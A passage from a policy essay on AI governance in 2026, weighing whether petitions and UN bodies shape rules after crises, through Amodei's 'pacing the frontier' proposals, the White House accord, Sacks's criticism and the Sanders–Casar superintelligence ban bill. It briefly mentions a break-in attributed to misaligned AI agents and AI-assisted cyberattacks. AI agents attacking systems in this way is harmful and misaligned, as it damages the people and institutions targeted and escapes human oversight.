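Leicht doubts that such alarms will change much. He wrote that a "wake-up call" becomes less likely as the policy world gets used to AI progress, so that a model that would have shocked officials two years ago becomes one more product launch. Events in 2026 partly contradict him, because Anthropic's Mythos model in April and the Hugging Face break-in in July both alarmed governments that had heard about AI for years. But Washington has so far responded with measures that require little of officials: a voluntary testing scheme in June and, in September, a one-page promise by companies to police themselves.

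Leicht largely agrees with the defenders on specificity. He expects many small opportunities instead of one big one, and wants advocates to have narrow proposals "in the drawer" that leaders could adopt at a crisis meeting at two in the morning. He thinks each proposal should use the language of the ministry that will apply it and should still work if leaders adopt only part of it. His model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one risk from one country and won the support of China and Russia, though he notes that it didn't last.

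Prepared material also goes out of date. The pause letter's limit, anything more powerful than GPT-4, would by now cover many cheap and ordinary models. More technical limits can age almost as badly. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October 2026 David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, attacked a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. The draft treated a model as frontier AI if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that Sacks argued would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A draft for 2029 should include a procedure for updating its numbers.

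Institutions can survive a hostile period if somebody wants what they produce. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and has since changed its prime minister twice and dropped "safety" from the institute's name, but the institute still tests models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's recent warning that present safety methods have "significant limitations", alongside Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global deal. The UN bodies have no single government backing them in this way. They depend on votes by many governments and on a few donors.

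Experts' plans may not match what the public wants after a crisis. Frightened voters might want the government to seize the AI labs, or to race harder because they blame China for the disaster. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because leaders there sidelined experts whose ideas didn't fit the public appetite for punishing Germany. Groups with other goals can also use a political opening. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, saw the aftermath of the November midterm elections as a chance to pass light-touch rules instead of heavy ones.

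### What the groundwork might be worth

Some invented numbers show how the argument depends on these conditions. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a window opens in time. If it does, there is a 25% chance that officials use the prepared material. If they use it, the chance of a good policy rises by 20 percentage points. The overall gain is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, so differences in their effect come from how far each could plausibly be from its starting value. The ranges below are also only illustrative.

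| Assumption | Starting value | Overall gain if ten points higher | Possible range | Overall gain across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A window opens in time | 40% | 2.5 points | 10% to 70% | 0.5 to 3.5 points |
| Officials use the material | 25% | 2.8 points | 2% to 60% | 0.2 to 4.8 points |
| Improvement if they use it | 20 points | 3.0 points | −10 to 40 points | −1.0 to 4.0 points |

Varying the improvement across its range changes the result by 5.0 points, slightly more than the 4.6 points from varying the chance that officials use the material. But advocates can do the most about the chance of use, because they can write a better draft but can't control when a crisis comes. The 25% chance of use could be the product of a 70% chance that the material is specific enough, a 60% chance that the institutions and people behind it are still around, and a 60% chance that the new leaders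 want this kind of remedy. If advocates prepare only a one-sentence statement, the 70% might fall to 10%, which would reduce the chance of use to 3.6% and the overall gain from 2 points to 0.3.

The improvement is the only number that can be negative, because a hurried government might adopt a badly drafted limit that pushes development into secret laboratories. It would be close to zero if somebody else would have had an equally good proposal ready.

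The value of a 2-point increase depends on how much the later policy is worth and on what else the same people could do. If they could instead raise the chance of passing a state bill by 20 points, the later policy would have to be worth ten times as much as the bill for the two options to be equally valuable. A working international limit on the most dangerous systems might be worth that much.

### The company leaders' year

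In 2026 the problems changed sharply and prominent people called for limits on AI, so the year is a partial test of the defence. Kingdon's account predicts that incidents will drive events, so the fact that they did doesn't refute the defence. The test depends on whose ideas people picked up afterwards.

In June, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, going further than Trump's executive order, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. The employees' letter of July came seven weeks later, so it can't have prompted his call for regulation.

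In his September essay, he went further and asked companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps: each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed within hours and that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

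In the year's clearest documented case of borrowing, Amodei's essay called his goal "pacing the frontier" and linked those words to the website of the employees' letter. But he had signed that letter, so he was partly repeating a slogan he already supported. He gave two other reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do.

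Amodei wrote that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter "made little sense back then" because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compared studying such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A defender of the letter could answer that it made the idea of a slowdown familiar, so that in 2026 Amodei had to explain only why the time had come. That is possible, but Amodei himself credits events rather than the letter.

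*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks responded quickly in September, asking why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. A company acting alone does not need permission. Anthropic later delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, about the nearest thing yet to the pause the 2023 letter demanded. But a company that slows down alone may lose ground, and Amodei had already noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

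On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the administration's own remedy, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu describes a one-page text with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei called the accord only a start, while Sacks treated it as the solution.

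The accord fits Friedman's remark quite well. It followed an alarming run of safety failures and included outside evaluators, which Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". But as far as anyone has documented, the idea came from a company's recent essay, not from a petition or a UN body, and it did not become law anywhere. The White House could take the part it liked without making it compulsory. Modular proposals, which Leicht recommends, are easier to adopt but also easier to weaken.

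### Sacks and "regulatory capture"

Amodei published his outline for legislation on 30 November. It had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier AI development more generally. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government would be able to block training or release. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

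On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed Burnham's proposal for a global pact on human control.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs while startups and firms with many small custom models could not. Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies, but this is mostly an argument about which developers to regulate, and lawmakers could exempt small ones. Sacks had said of the earlier Anthropic bill that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". An exemption would leave a gap, though, because small models that anyone can download and modify also carry risks.

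The charge also suggests a use for independent scientists. A university researcher on the UN Panel doesn't sell models or gain market share from an audit requirement. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with the AI leaders, who had become a political liability. If executives are poor messengers, an assessment by people outside the companies becomes more valuable, provided that politicians don't dismiss those people as controlled by rich donors.

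The executives' calls for regulation have produced little so far. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said their warnings had met "political intransigence in Washington". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That description fits the White House, but is less accurate for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

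People who worry more than Amodei does were unhappy too. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wanted an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations based on one of the existing international plans. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

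Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticized the length of Anthropic's waiting period. The company promised not to use a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable in the first 14 days after training it. Häggström supposed that six more generations might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the critical point. Even if every wait delayed the next generation by its full length, six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would give a delay of about 12 to 18 months, close to the low end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because older models could still help with the research.

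More radical drafts were therefore already available when Amodei wrote his plan, and he chose not to use them, which shows that a ready proposal still needs a powerful person who wants it.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September that is much closer to the earlier petitions. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place, and require federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The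 Act would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

The bill provides an agency, penalties and a definition, which answers Dean Ball's earlier complaint that the Statement on Superintelligence named no mechanism. It came 11 months after the statement, which seems to fit defenders' prediction that a detailed plan follows a public demand.

However, the wording makes it doubtful that the bill borrowed directly from the statement. The statement concerned AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and it allowed for lifting the prohibition. Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test is much easier to meet than the statement's, and a court might find that some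 present models already meet it. If the drafters consulted the statement, they didn't use its narrower definition. Their summary of the bill doesn't cite the statement, or any other petition or UN report.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) shows Sanders speaking at a conference called the Pro-Human Assembly eight days before the bill's introduction. These personal links make some influence likely, but we can't tell from them whether campaigners gave Sanders the idea or came to support a senator who already had it.

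Events and Sanders's own politics explain much of the call to ban superintelligence, even without the petitions. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, reported that the two lawmakers acted after a string of AI-powered cyberattacks. Sanders spoke of a frightening new story nearly every day. He had already been the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on building data centres, and Casar wanted Democrats to become "AI populists" who would side with workers against billionaires. Both men had reason to distrust Big Tech without an open letter, but the older petitions may still have led them to target superintelligence in particular, which isn't an obvious target for a campaign about jobs and wealth.

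The UN's role is even less visible. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Burnham used the General Assembly in September to offer Britain as an "honest broker" for global principles on frontier AI, but he plans to seek the agreement through the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that on 30 November he asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. That sounds like a red line, though he also had a more recent reason to worry, because AI had apparently assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. The one clear reference between the UN process and the executives' campaign uses the campaign to support the UN process, with the Center on International Cooperation citing Amodei's September warning to explain why the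 Global Dialogue matters.

In Kingdon's terms, the problems had become hard to ignore by autumn 2026 and there were plenty of policies, but the politics in Washington hadn't changed enough for a law to pass. This supports the general account of how policy windows work, but gives much less support to the claim that petitions or UN bodies supply the policies adopted when a window opens.

### The calendar to 2029

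Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. Londono observed that members of the new Congress want stricter rules than the White House does, and that Trump can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so for two years Congress can probably enact only what Trump will sign or what many Republicans will support against him.

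| Date | Event | Why it matters for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | New Congress meets | Prepared federal bills get a friendlier hearing |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Governments try to agree on common understandings |
| 2027 | First full report of the UN Panel | The evidence base becomes more than preliminary |
| 2027 | British presidency of the G20 | Burnham seeks a deal on human control of AI |
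| September 2027 | Review of the Global Digital Compact | Governments may decide whether the UN bodies continue |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election | The winner could bring a different view of the UN |
| 20 January 2029 | Presidential inauguration | New officials can start to change policy |
| 11 February 2029 | Panel members' terms end | The Panel needs new or reappointed members |

The Panel presents its yearly report at the Global Dialogue, so its first full report should be available for the New York meeting in May. The Center on International Cooperation expects the months before that meeting to determine whether broad participation leads to shared political understanding. If governments agree on definitions and a form for reporting incidents, a later president will be able to use them, but another list of themes would leave that president with little more than contacts.

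The United Nations appointed the Panel's members until 11 February 2029, 22 days after the US presidential inauguration, when a new administration will barely have started to fill its senior posts. The governments that outvoted the United States on the first appointments could do so again on the next ones, but they will also have to find money for the Panel.
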